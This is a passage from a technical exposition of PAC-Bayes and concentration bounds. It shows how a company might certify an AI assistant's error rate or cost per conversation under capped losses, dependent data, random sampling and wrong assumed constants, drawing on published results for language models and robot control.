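4. Add the margin Δ × √((ln(1/prior weight) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)) to the empirical risk, where Δ is the width of the smoothed loss's range and m is the number of documents.

This is the Hoeffding-type bound from the first section, with Δ in place of C and a posterior that puts all its weight on one model, so the KL divergence is ln(1/that model's prior weight).

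The certified bound on loss was 12.12 bits per token, below the 15.62 of a uniform guess. The certified model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on held-out text and often wrote ungrammatically, so nobody would want to release it. GPT-2 small trained in the ordinary way had a loss of only 4.35 bits, but its description is so long that its bound was 70.76.

Unlike clipping, smoothing changes the model rather than the loss. If an operator served the smoothed model, the certificate would cover that model's log-loss in full. However, with α = 0.01, the smoothed model picks a random token from the whole vocabulary 1% of the time, so a 200-token answer would contain two such tokens on average. The operator would probably serve the unsmoothed model instead, and its log-loss is still unbounded.

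Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, give guarantees for models that people use. They count tokens instead of documents, and 1.2 trillion tokens allow a much longer description of the model. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, the paper also changes the quantity it bounds to the average, over the contexts that occur in the data, of the expected loss on the next token given that context. The difference between a loss and its expectation given the past averages zero however the tokens depend on one another. Azuma's inequality requires only this and a bounded loss, so the guarantee needs no mixing coefficient.

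For versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to 2 bits, the certificates were 4.28 bits per token at 7 billion parameters, 4.51 at 13 billion and 6.39 at 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for a uniform guess. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not cover contexts missing from the data, but argue that it is still informative because the next token is often hard to predict even in a known context. This restriction suits antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and mutate them.

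The company's certificate for the assistant with two database copies would become true with a similar change of target. The certified bound on the error rate is 0.022, but the long-run risk is 0.255. The bound does hold for the average chance of error in the 10,000 conversations that took place, given what had happened before each one, because the current copy served them all.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) argues that such bounds hold for the compressed or rounded model and may fail for the original. This is a serious objection to the GPT-2 result, but it matters less for LLaMA2 because an operator could serve the 2-bit version, which still generates good text.

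Later work has tightened the bounds and extended them to other tasks. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) account for the variance of the loss and find that it falls as models and their training data grow together. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to optimised prompts, where the prior must be informative because the number of possible prompts is large. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 15.62 and 17.97 for uniform guessing. With a calibration set of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the GPT-2 bound rose to 20.11, worse than guessing.

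Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify the share of tasks that a model solves, which is closer to what users care about. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and database queries. The reward is always 1 or 0, so it is bounded by design. The model's answers are random, and their distribution depends on the model being scored. Zhu and colleagues therefore rewrite each answer as a fixed function of the question, the model and random noise that has the same distribution for every model.

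In one study, researchers first trained a large update to the weights, then trained a student model, with a much smaller update, to imitate the result, and computed the bound for the student. The student's certified accuracy was within 6–11% of its measured accuracy in four domains, and above the untrained model's accuracy in all of them. About 2.2 points of the difference come from scoring only 4,096 tasks, since √(ln(3/0.05)/(2 × 4,096)) ≈ 0.022.

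Accuracy has a known range because every wrong answer counts the same. If the company certified its assistant's accuracy, a wrong answer that costs $100,000 would count no more than one that costs $10.

### Drawing conversations at random from a finished log

Random sampling addresses dependence. Suppose the company has an archive of 1,000,000 finished conversations and can have staff judge 10,000 of them. If staff judge consecutive conversations, the company needs a mixing coefficient. If a random number generator picks the conversations, the proof uses only the randomness of the sampling, so the archive's scores can be any fixed list of numbers. Lotfi and colleagues note in their first paper that whether draws from a set are independent depends on how one samples, not on what the set contains.

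The company would normally sample without replacement, so that it never judges a conversation twice. The draws are then slightly dependent, but this helps. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), Hoeffding showed in 1963 how to carry his inequality over from sampling with replacement, although that version ignores how fast the uncertainty falls as the sample approaches the whole list. The Hoeffding–Serfling inequality in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) corrects this. For a list of N losses with a range of width C and a sample of n, it implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

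archive average ≤ sample average + C × √((1 − (n − 1)/N) × ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Suppose the stale copy of the database served 300,000 of the million archived conversations, with an error rate of 50%, and the current copy served the rest, with an error rate of 1%. The error rate in the archive is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.157. Ten thousand consecutive conversations would usually have an error rate of about 1% or about 50%, while a random sample of the same size would have one of about 15.7%. Adding the margin of 0.012 gives a certificate of about 0.169, and the company doesn't need to know that there are two copies. If the archive held only 20,000 conversations, the margin would fall to 0.0087, because the company would have judged half of them.

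The PAC-Bayes proof works here too. Hoeffding's comparison covers every convex function, including the exponential in step 1, so the exponential moment is no larger than for independent draws. The other steps do not change. The prior may depend on the archive, as long as it does not depend on which conversations the generator picked.

Random sampling does not remove the tail problem, because the width C must still cover the whole archive. An archive of 1,000,000 conversations would contain about ten of the $100,000 accidents, and a random sample of 10,000 would miss all ten with probability 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90. But an archive is finite and its conversations are over, so the company can search it. If the accounts department lists every payment above $1,000, the company can add those up exactly and sample only from the rest. The ten accidents add exactly $1 to the average. On a typical sample, the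 certificate for the remaining conversations is $1.11, so the combined certificate is $2.11, compared with an actual average of $1.40. This works for payments by the version that produced the archive. The ledger does not show what another version would have cost, or which customers left.

The certificate applies only to the archive. The assistant changes copies about once in 100,000 conversations, so next month the stale copy might serve most conversations or almost none, and the error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. Lotfi and colleagues describe the same restriction for language models. When they sample 1,024-token stretches of their dataset, the bound is 12.09 bits, almost the same as for documents. But the randomness then comes from sampling a fixed, finite dataset, and no longer from the process that produced the text.

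### Resetting the environment between trials

Robotics researchers can get independence by running separate trials. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, treat a whole run of a robot as one observation. They assume that the environments, such as rooms with obstacles or objects to grasp, are independent draws from one distribution. The robot's position at each moment depends on its position just before, but this doesn't matter, because the bound counts runs. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1. Their theorem has the same left-hand side as the clipping inequality above, with p the average cost and q the expected cost, and on the right

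(KL + ln(2√N/δ))/N,

where N is the number of environments.

Their hardware experiment used a 75-gram drone that had to fly for five seconds without hitting a cylinder or the surrounding net, and then land safely. The prior gave equal weight to 100 simple steering rules. After 1,000 simulated environments, the certificate guaranteed, with 99% confidence, that the drone would succeed in at least 88.6% of new environments. It succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights.

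The 88.6% applies to environments drawn from the simulator's generator. Of the 20 real flights, 18 succeeded, which is consistent with 88.6% but also with a much lower rate, because the 95% lower confidence limit is 72%. The flights took place in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres, and the drone had no obstacle sensor. Majumdar and colleagues instead calculated the sensor readings from positions reported by a motion-tracking system. The theorem still holds, but a drone in a street would meet wires and pedestrians that the generator never produces.

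Majumdar and colleagues extend the guarantee to a new distribution of environments by assuming that its KL divergence from the old one is at most some number B. In a simulation with a wheeled robot, they made the obstacles in the test environments larger on average and calculated B = 0.0819 from the two known distributions. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and the robot succeeded about 91.8% of the time. Outside a simulation, B is another assumed constant. No finite B is valid if the new distribution gives any probability to environments that the old one cannot produce.

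Resetting a system between trials may not make them independent, so counting them also requires care. *PAC-DP* (2026) reports 200 successes in 200 executions on a real robot arm. The experiment used four tasks with five trajectories each, and the arm repeated every trajectory ten times without feedback. If all 200 executions were independent, the failure rate would be below 1.5% with 95% confidence. If the repetitions of a trajectory count as only one trial, there were 20 trials, and the 95% upper limit is 13.9%. The paper does not present the experiment as a comprehensive benchmark.

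The company could test its assistant the same way, with a fresh copy of the database and no shared memory for each run. The runs would be independent if they were truly isolated, which evaluators of AI agents have sometimes wrongly assumed. But if every reset connects the assistant to the current copy, the error rate in the trials is 1%. The certificate of 0.022 then holds for the trials but is far below the deployed error rate of 0.255, because the reset removes the dependence by removing the stale copy, which causes most of the errors. The company could instead choose the copy at random for each run, but it would need to know how often each copy serves real customers in the long run, which a short log could not reveal.

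### Whether the problem has only moved

A critic can say that these procedures only move the unverified part from the assumption to the gap between the certified quantity and the real risk. The company no longer has to guess a variance proxy or a mixing coefficient, but it does have to guess the expected loss above $1,000 and how much next month will differ from this archive. For robots, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) argues that the gap between simulation and reality rules out rigorous statistical conclusions about the real world from simulation alone. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, likewise treats how the data arise as central to whether a PAC-Bayes guarantee is meaningful.

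Defenders answer that the gap is at least stated openly. Zhu and colleagues write that their bounds hold only if the deployment distribution matches the training distribution, and they exclude tools whose behaviour changes over time. If the company wrongly assumes σ = $2, it publishes a false number, whereas if it clips at $1,000, it publishes a valid bound, and anyone who reads the definition can see what the bound omits. This helps only as long as the definition stays attached to the number, because "at most $1.11 per conversation" without the word "clipped" is as misleading as a certificate with a wrong σ.

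The critic is right that the gap is as hard to bound from the log as the constant was. But the defenders' procedures replace an obscure question with one that somebody may be able to answer. Nobody at the company knows the variance proxy of its losses, but the person who sets the assistant's permissions may well know whether one conversation can cost more than $1,000. An insurer could also cover everything above that amount, so that the company pays only the clipped loss and the premium, although the insurer would then have to estimate the $0.99. None of this makes it easier to predict what will happen next month.

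Robotics researchers have also tried to measure the gap. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a project in which Hsu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulation, fine-tuned it in a laboratory with a PAC-Bayes guarantee, and then tested it in real indoor spaces. The guarantee thus rests on environments that are closer to the real ones than a simulator's. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between a simulator and the real system with a stated probability, using Chebyshev's inequality, which requires a variance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* combines a few real trials with many simulated ones, and its bounds are tighter than those from the real trials alone when the simulator predicts reality well enough.

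Zhu and colleagues apply this remedy by collecting labelled examples from the new distribution. If the model was chosen without looking at those examples, the bound no longer includes a penalty for the model's description, and only the ordinary test-set margin remains. For an error rate measured on 1,000 conversations drawn at random from next month's archive, that margin is √(3/2,000) ≈ 0.039, but the company can't draw the sample until the month is over.

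## The case for bounds that need fewer unknown constants

Clipping and random sampling change what the company measures. Many theorists would rather leave the loss and the log unchanged and prove a theorem that replaces the assumed constant with a statistic computed from the log. This works well for the variance of capped losses. It also works for dependent data if the company accepts a different definition of risk or can observe when its system restarts. If the loss has no cap, the company can estimate only part of the constant from the log.

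### Estimating the variance of a capped loss

The $20 cap gave a certificate of $1.40 because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance possible under the cap. This is 100 squared dollars, reached when half of the conversations cost $20 and the other half cost nothing. The variance in the company's log, with its 400 wrong answers at $10 each, is only 3.84 squared dollars.

An empirical Bernstein inequality uses the variance in the log. Take one version fixed in advance, independent conversations and a loss between 0 and C. Maurer and Pontil's inequality of 2009, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reproduces, then gives a margin of

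√(2 × sample variance × ln(2/δ)/n) + 7C ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The 2 in ln(2/δ) appears because the sample variance could also be too low, so the proof splits the failure probability between the two possible errors. For the $20 cap, the terms are $0.053 and $0.017 and the certificate is $0.47, compared with $0.64 from Hoeffding's inequality.

The second term accounts for losses that are missing from the log. It is about 0.00086 × C, equivalent to a loss at the cap in about 9 of every 10,000 conversations. If the company raised the cap to $1,000, the first term would stay at $0.053 and the second would rise to $0.86. At a cap of $100,000, the second term would be $86. The bound can use the variance estimated from the log only because the range of possible losses has already been specified.

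*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) credits Tolstikhin and Seldin (2013) with the first PAC-Bayes version of the empirical Bernstein bound, which averages the sample variance over the posterior. The coin-betting paper's own version is informative only if a complexity term is at most n/2, which the company can check from its log.

*PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj, 2019) avoids the variance by putting the observed squared loss directly into step 1 of the PAC-Bayes proof.

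1. Fix a positive η below 1/C and let x = η × loss. Then x is never above u = ηC, which is less than 1.

2. For every such x, exp(−x − cx²) ≤ 1 − x, as long as c is at least (−ln(1 − u) − u)/u².

3. Take expectations and use 1 − y ≤ exp(−y). The result is E exp(η(risk − loss) − cη² × loss²) ≤ 1.

The earlier second-moment bound had M, an expectation, where this inequality has the squared loss itself. The other steps of the proof do not change, and they give

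risk ≤ empirical risk + cη × (average squared loss in the log) + (KL + ln(1/δ))/(ηn).

Suppose the company fixed η = 0.03 before it opened the log. With the $20 cap, u is 0.6 and c is about 0.88. The average squared loss is 4 squared dollars, so the two terms are about $0.105 and $0.167 and the certificate is $0.67. This is less than half the $1.40 from Hoeffding's bound with the same cap and KL of 47, and close to the $0.62 that the company got by vouching for M = 5.

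Step 2 shows why the cap is necessary. When x is above 1, the right-hand side is negative and the left-hand side is positive, so the inequality fails for every c. Since η must be below 1/C, the last term of the bound is always more than 50C/10,000, or 0.5% of the cap, which is $500 for a cap of $100,000. Mhammedi and colleagues also prove that for any smaller value of c, some distribution violates the inequality.

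The bound that Mhammedi and colleagues recommend replaces the squared loss with the squared difference between a version's loss and the loss of a reference model trained on the other half of the data. If training on half of the data gives nearly the same model as training on all of it, this difference is close to zero even when many answers are wrong. But the bound also has an extra term of order at most C/√n, which does not grow with the KL.

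They compared their bound with one by Maurer, which uses the same binary KL divergence as the clipping certificate, on eight classification tasks with logistic regression. The loss was always 0 or 1, so its cap was known. Their bound was tighter on six tasks and looser on the two smallest, which had 244 and 560 examples. On the largest, with 24,130 examples, it certified an error rate of 0.195 against Maurer's 0.234, and the measured test error was 0.168.

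### Second moments without a cap

Other bounds don't need the cap. Haddouche and Guedj's *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses Through Supermartingales* assumes only that the loss has bounded variance. A supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value, given everything so far, is at most the current value. If the claim about M was true, the money of the gambler who bet against it was a supermartingale. By a version of Markov's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

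An elementary inequality shows how a bound of this kind can use the log without a cap. For every real x,

exp(x − x²/6) ≤ 1 + x + x²/3.

Let x = t(risk − loss), which has expectation zero. Taking expectations then gives E exp(x − x²/6) ≤ exp(t² × variance/3). The squared deviation on the left has weight 1/6 and comes from the logged data. The variance on the right has weight 1/3 and is a property of the process, so two thirds of the total weight still falls on a number that somebody has to assume.

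The same proportions appear in the second-moment bound of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues that leaves no λ to fix. Its margin is

(2/√6) × √(S × (KL + ln(ξ/δ))/n), with S = average squared loss in the log + 2 × expected squared loss + 1,

where ξ = 2en(n + 1)² ln(en). In the company's case ln(ξ/δ) is about 34.6. If the company vouches for M = 5, S is 4 + 10 + 1 = 15, the margin is $0.29 and the certificate is $0.69. The simpler bound with a single vouched M gave $0.62. Having an empirical part has therefore not made the certificate smaller here, mostly because freedom from λ costs more than 30 nats.

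Suppose the wholesale accident is possible. On 90% of logs the first part of S is still 4, but the expected squared loss is about 100,004. With that value the formula gives a margin of about $33, but the theorem no longer applies because it requires S × KL to be at most n. A company that vouched for M = 5 would still publish a margin of $0.69.

No proof can remove the remainder for every non-negative loss with a finite second moment. A bound without it would contain only observable terms, so it would give a finite upper limit on the risk calculated from the log, which is impossible by the argument about tail bounds. In the inequality above, dropping x²/3 would leave 1 + x, which is negative when a loss exceeds the risk by more than 1/t.

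The remainder is hard to estimate even roughly. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* calls such bounds semi-empirical and points out that the expected squared loss is an average over the posterior. The company chose the posterior by looking at the log, so the logged conversations are no longer an independent sample for estimating that average. The paper's own constant is averaged over the prior, which makes it easier to estimate, but an estimate is still not an upper limit.

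The same paper remarks that if t stays above some positive minimum t₁, its constant is finite whenever the risk is, and can be set to risk/t₁. Assuming only that the risk is finite gives no useful bound by itself, although it looks like a much weaker assumption. The constant enters the bound multiplied by t, and t × risk/t₁ is at least the risk, so the bound reduces to the risk being at most itself plus something positive.

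Some recent bounds assume a moment of lower order. Aminian's *Generalization Bounds for Heavy-Tailed Losses* needs a bound only on the moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, and the margin then shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)). At n = 10,000 this factor is 0.01 for ε = 1 and 0.046 for ε = 0.5. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that assuming bounds on higher moments improves the rate from 1/√n towards 1/n. The company still has to vouch for a bound on some moment, but it can choose which one, and a weaker claim requires more data.

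### The average conditional risk

For dependent data, supermartingales remove the mixing coefficient, as Azuma's inequality did for the LLaMA2 certificates. Step 1 of the proof used independence to multiply n factors. Without independence, we can replace the risk in the i-th factor with the conditional risk, which is the expected loss of conversation i given everything that happened before it. If the loss is between 0 and C, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the expected value of each factor, given that past, by exp(t²C²/8). Taking expectations from the last factor back to the first then bounds the expected product by exp(nt²C²/8), just as for independent conversations.

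The margin is therefore the same as under independence, 0.012 for an error rate and one fixed version. What it now limits is

(1/n) × (sum over i of the expected loss of conversation i, given conversations 1 to i − 1).

If the conversations are independent, each term equals the risk. Otherwise the average describes the path that the log happened to take.

Suppose the assistant with two database copies starts with the current copy and switches to the stale one after 9,000 of the 10,000 conversations. The average conditional risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.059. The empirical risk will be close to that, so the certificate is about 0.071, which correctly bounds the average conditional risk. But the next conversation has an error rate of 0.50. The expected error rate over the next 10,000 conversations is about 0.48, because the assistant will probably still be on the stale copy for most of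 them, and the long-run risk is 0.255. A manager who uses 0.071 as a forecast for next month will underestimate the error rate by a factor of almost seven.

To infer the long-run risk from the risk on the observed path, the company again needs the mixing coefficient. The order database that breaks and recovers is a favourable case. In most logs of 10,000 conversations, the share with a broken database is within about 5 percentage points of its long-run value of 20%, so the two risks are close. But the company can conclude this only if it knows that the database changes state often.

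The average conditional risk is the right quantity for some uses. For example, an auditor who wants to know how the assistant performed last quarter, allowing for chance, doesn't need a forecast. A PAC-Bayes bound also covers versions that never ran. For those, it limits the average risk they would have had in the situations that arose while another version was answering.

If the loss has no cap, a moment bound is needed again, this time a conditional one. The supermartingale in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* contains, for each conversation, the expected squared loss given the past. If each wrong answer costs $10, this is 1 squared dollar while the current copy serves and 50 while the stale copy does. In the log with a switch after 9,000 conversations, it averages 5.9, so M = 5 would be false for that path. The paper leaves open whether a bounded p-th moment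 alone is enough for a PAC-Bayes bound that holds at all sample sizes at once.

Supermartingale methods are often promoted for giving bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once, which helps with sequential monitoring. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that any PAC-Bayes bound can be made to do this by adding a logarithmic term, about 19 nats at n = 10,000. In their view, the main advantage of supermartingale methods is that they can describe data in which later observations depend on earlier ones.

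### Processes that restart at random times

A preprint of October 2026 bounds the long-run risk itself and mostly uses quantities that the company can count. Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, consider processes that restart from time to time, in the sense that what follows a restart is independent of what came before and always has the same distribution. The stretch between two restarts is a cycle. Conversations within a cycle may depend on one another in any way. The conditions are that

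- the loss lies between 0 and 1;
- the cycles are independent and identically distributed, with a finite mean length;
- the company can see when each restart happens.

Choose a length u in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run risk of one fixed version differs from the average loss over completed cycles by at most

[3√(H × L) + 2u(L + 1) + T + N × tail(u)]/D.

D is the total length of the completed cycles, and N is their number plus one. H is the sum of the squared lengths of the completed cycles that are no longer than u, and T is the total length of the longer ones. L is ln(J/δ), where J = 2(1 + log₂(n/u)) with the logarithm rounded up. The company can compute all of these from the log, but not tail(u), the expected length of a cycle when every cycle of length u or less counts as zero. The inequality is "self-normalised" because the observed cycle lengths set the scale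 of the margin, whereas other bounds use a variance or a mixing coefficient.

For the order database, every conversation with a working database can count as a restart. Most cycles then have length 1, and an outage produces a cycle of length 26 on average. A typical log of 10,000 conversations has about 8,000 cycles. With u = 100, H is about 87,000 and L is 5.77, and the countable terms add up to a margin of about 0.37. The uncountable term, with tail(100) = 0.022, adds 0.018.

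This margin is poor. The Markov-chain bound of Karagulyan and Alquier gives about 0.19 for the same version if the company knows the pseudo-spectral gap, and about 0.22 with the gap it estimated from faults and recoveries. But that bound requires the engineers to list the states of the chain. Here an outage can take any form, with any number of hidden stages, as long as what happens after a recovery doesn't depend on what came before it. The process need not be a Markov chain. Banerjee and Alquier describe a queue in which each customer needs two time slots. Its length is not Markov, but the queue restarts whenever it is empty.

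For the assistant with two copies, each conversation with the current copy can count as a restart. If the log contains no switch, all cycles have length 1 and the terms that can be counted from the log add up to 0.207. An operator who leaves out the last term would certify an error rate of 0.217, when the true rate is 0.255. The true tail(100) is about 1.0, because one cycle in 100,000 is long and these long cycles average 100,000 conversations. Including the last term makes the bound valid but too large to be useful.

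Dividing tail(u) by the mean cycle length gives the long-run share of conversations that take place in cycles longer than u. This share is 1.8% for the database and about 50% for the two copies. An engineer may be able to limit it from knowledge of the system, which is hard to imagine for a β-mixing coefficient. The system can also be designed so that the share is zero. If a timer reloaded the current copy and cleared all other memory at least once every 100 conversations, no cycle could be longer than 100 and every remaining term could be counted.

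Banerjee and Alquier show that if the probability of long cycles falls exponentially, the missing term, tail(u), can be of order (ln n)/n for a suitable u, far below the leading term of order 1/√n. If the probability falls only as length^(−a), with a between 1 and 2, the missing term can be as large as the rest of the bound. They concede that dropping it leaves an interval that is valid only in the limit of large n, not at a finite sample size.

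Dropping the term does not harm learning, because in their PAC-Bayes bound it is the same for every version of the assistant and so does not affect which posterior minimises the bound. The company can train on the countable part alone, though it can't quote that part as a certificate. Banerjee and Alquier prove that, when long cycles are exponentially rare, the result of this training is nearly as good as with independent data.

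### The families side by side

| Family | Computed from the log | Still assumed | Risk that the bound limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein (Mhammedi and colleagues) | Variance or average squared loss | Independence, a cap on the loss | Expected loss |
| Second moment (Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues) | Average squared loss, one third of the charge | Independence, a bound on the expected squared loss | Expected loss |
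| Martingale, capped loss | Empirical risk | A cap on the loss | Average conditional risk on the observed path |
| Martingale, uncapped loss (*A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*) | Empirical risk | A bound on each expected squared loss given the past | Average conditional risk on the observed path |
| Restarting process (Banerjee and Alquier) | Lengths of the cycles | A cap, independent cycles, visible restarts, tail(u) | Long-run expected loss |

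### Testing only what the proof uses

Another option is to test only the part of the assumption that the proof needs. A proof usually relies on one consequence of its assumption, and that consequence may be testable when the assumption isn't. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) develops this idea for agnostic learning. The task there is to find a rule nearly as accurate as the best one in some class, even though an adversary may have corrupted some of the labels. Fast algorithms for this often assume that the inputs are Gaussian. The paper pairs the learner with a tester and imposes two requirements.

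- Composability: whatever the distribution, it is unlikely that the tester accepts the data and the learner's output breaks its guarantee.
- Completeness: if the assumption is true, the tester probably accepts.

The tester may accept data that violate the assumption, as long as the learner still works on them. This freedom matters because no finite sample can establish that data are close to Gaussian in total variation. For halfspaces (rules that split the space with a flat boundary), the proof uses the Gaussian assumption only to show that low-degree polynomials approximate the rule well. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that this approximation also holds for any distribution whose low-degree moments are close to the Gaussian ones, and the tester checks those moments.

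For a fixed accuracy, the tester-learner pair runs in time polynomial in the number of dimensions, as the learner alone does. For other problems, adding a tester can make the running time much longer. For convex sets in d dimensions, a known learner takes time of roughly d^√d, ignoring its dependence on the accuracy, while any tester-learner pair needs time exponential in d.

PAC-Bayes proofs can also assume more than they use, as the company's $0.60 certificate shows. The gambler's test refuted the claim that σ is at most $2, but the proof uses the sub-Gaussian inequality only at t = −λ/n = −0.05. For the process that costs $10 with probability 0.04, the exponential moment at that point is exp(0.0041), which is below the exp(0.005) allowed by σ = $2. The inequality therefore holds where the proof needs it, even though the assumption is false.

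To test this consequence, take logarithms and divide by 0.05. It becomes

risk ≤ −20 × ln E exp(−0.05 × loss) + $0.10.

The variable exp(−0.05 × loss) lies between 0 and 1 for any non-negative loss, so the company can use its log to compute valid limits on the variable's expectation even without a cap on the loss. For this process the right-hand side is $0.417, just above the risk of $0.40. If the accident is possible, the expectation changes by only about 1 in 100,000, so the right-hand side barely changes, but the risk rises to $1.40. The company can measure everything in the inequality except the risk, which is the quantity it wanted to bound.

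Any other tester would have the same problem. Suppose a tester and a certificate together satisfied composability for every process with non-negative losses and a finite mean. A bound that equals the certificate when the tester accepts, and infinity when it rejects, would then be a valid upper limit on the risk, so it would have to be infinite on at least 95% of logs from any such process. One such process is an assistant whose loss is always zero. On at least 95% of its logs, the tester would have to reject or the certificate would have to be infinite, so completeness would fail.

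Rubinfeld and Vasilyan avoid this because their loss is an error, which is at most 1. Their tester and learner discard inputs with very large coordinates, which adds at most the probability of those inputs to the error rate. Empirical Bernstein bounds offer something similar for PAC-Bayes when the loss is capped and conversations are independent. The company measures the variance, which is the consequence that the proof uses, and a high variance makes the certificate larger instead of causing the data to be rejected.

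A cap is not enough when conversations are dependent, because no useful limit on an error rate holds for every stationary ergodic process. Composability would have to cover a narrower class, such as processes with independent cycles and a given tail(100), and someone would have to vouch that the assistant belongs to that class.

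## How far a wrong constant changes a certificate

All of the approaches so far leave someone to vouch for a number, such as a variance proxy, a pseudo-spectral gap or a limit on long cycles. That person will rarely get it exactly right, so the value of a certificate depends on how a small error in the number affects it. The theorems do not imply that a 10% error in the constant changes the guarantee by roughly 10%. The sub-Gaussian theorem in *PAC$^m$-Bayes* (2020), for example, requires the assumed constant s to be at least as large as the true constant of every model with positive prior weight. If the true constant of even one of these models exceeds s by any amount, the theorem no longer applies.

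Repeating the proof with the true constant shows how much of the certificate still holds. For the sub-Gaussian bound, the dollar figure hardly changes, but the stated confidence can fall to zero.

### A variance proxy that is 10% too low

With the best λ, the certificate's margin above the empirical risk is

σ√(2(KL + ln(1/δ))/n).

The margin is proportional to σ, the square root of the proxy. If the true proxy is 10% above the assumed one, the correct margin is √1.1 ≈ 1.049 times the published one. For the company's $0.60 certificate, which has a $0.20 margin, the correction is about one cent.

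To find the confidence, let σ² be the assumed proxy and qσ² the true one.

1. Step 1 of the proof now gives E exp(λ(R − r)) ≤ exp(λ²qσ²/(2n)).

2. The other steps do not change. For any δ′, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the posterior average of λ(R − r) is at most KL + λ²qσ²/(2n) + ln(1/δ′).

3. The company published the same statement with σ² in place of qσ² and δ in place of δ′. The two limits coincide when ln(1/δ′) = ln(1/δ) − λ²σ²(q − 1)/(2n).

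4. At the λ that the company used, λ²σ²/(2n) equals KL + ln(1/δ). So the proof guarantees only that the failure probability is at most

δ′ = δ × exp((KL + ln(1/δ)) × (q − 1)).

The KL divergence multiplies the error in the proxy inside an exponent, so a small error can void a certificate when the KL is large. If δ = 0.05 and the true proxy is 10% larger than the assumed one (q = 1.1), the limit on the probability that the certificate fails is 0.067 for a KL of 0. For a KL of 100, the formula gives about 1,500, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee is lost once q − 1 reaches ln(1/δ)/(KL + ln(1/δ)), which is 2.9% for a KL of 100 and 6% for the company's KL of 47.

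Using a different λ in the analysis from the one in the certificate helps little for a posterior with a KL of at most 100, where the best choice moves the threshold only from 2.9% to 3.0%. The change is larger for a single fixed version, because the analyst can choose λ freely, as in Alquier's proof for one predictor. The limit then becomes δ^(1/q), which is 0.066 at q = 1.1 and never reaches 1. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2020) uses the two-sided tail formula δ = 2 exp(−nε²/(2σ²)) for a deviation ε, which gives a similar figure, 0.070.

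The error matters less if it affects only a few versions. If versions with a total prior weight w have a proxy q times the assumed value and the rest are as assumed, the limit on the failure probability is δ × (1 − w + w × exp((KL + ln(1/δ))(q − 1))). For δ = 0.05, a KL of 100, q = 1.1 and w = one in a million, this is 0.0515.

### How often the certificate actually fails

The formula gives an upper limit on the failure probability, and the actual rate may be far lower. Suppose that one fixed version's average loss over 10,000 conversations is close to normally distributed, with a variance proxy equal to its variance. The company's 95% certificate then fails for about 0.7% of logs if the company uses the right proxy, and for about 1.0% if the true proxy is 10% higher than the one it uses.

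With many versions, however, the collapse can be real. In an invented worst case, the company has e^100 versions with the same risk, and their losses are normal and independent of one another, even on the same conversation. The prior is uniform, and the company picks the version with the lowest empirical risk, so the KL is 100. These are the failure rates of a nominal 95% certificate:

| True proxy / assumed proxy | Share of logs on which the certificate fails |
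|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.14% |
| 1.03 | 2.8% |
| 1.05 | 17% |
| 1.10 | nearly 100% |

A certificate computed with a proxy 10% too low is almost always false, but in a typical log the chosen version's risk exceeds it by less than 2% of the margin. With an assumed σ of $2 and 10,000 conversations, the margin is about $0.29 and the excess is about half a cent.

The engineer is right in the sense that an approximate constant still supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the risk is at most a slightly larger figure, but it does not support the claim that the published figure holds with slightly less than 95% confidence. The first claim is enough for most decisions. A company that prints "$0.69 per conversation" probably does not care whether the truth is $0.695, but a regulator who uses the figure as a hard threshold, or an auditor who counts how often certificates are false, would care.

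Real versions of an assistant also agree on most conversations, unlike the versions in the worst case. Luck therefore inflates the score of the best version less, and the certificate fails less often.

### Which proxy the error refers to

In the company's log, the error in the assumed proxy seems to be much larger than 10%. The estimated σ was about $3.80, so the true proxy is about 3.6 times the assumed value of 4 squared dollars. With a KL of 47, the formula for δ′ then gives a huge value. Yet the certificate is sound for the process that costs $10 with probability 0.04, because that process satisfies the sub-Gaussian inequality at the one point where the proof uses it.

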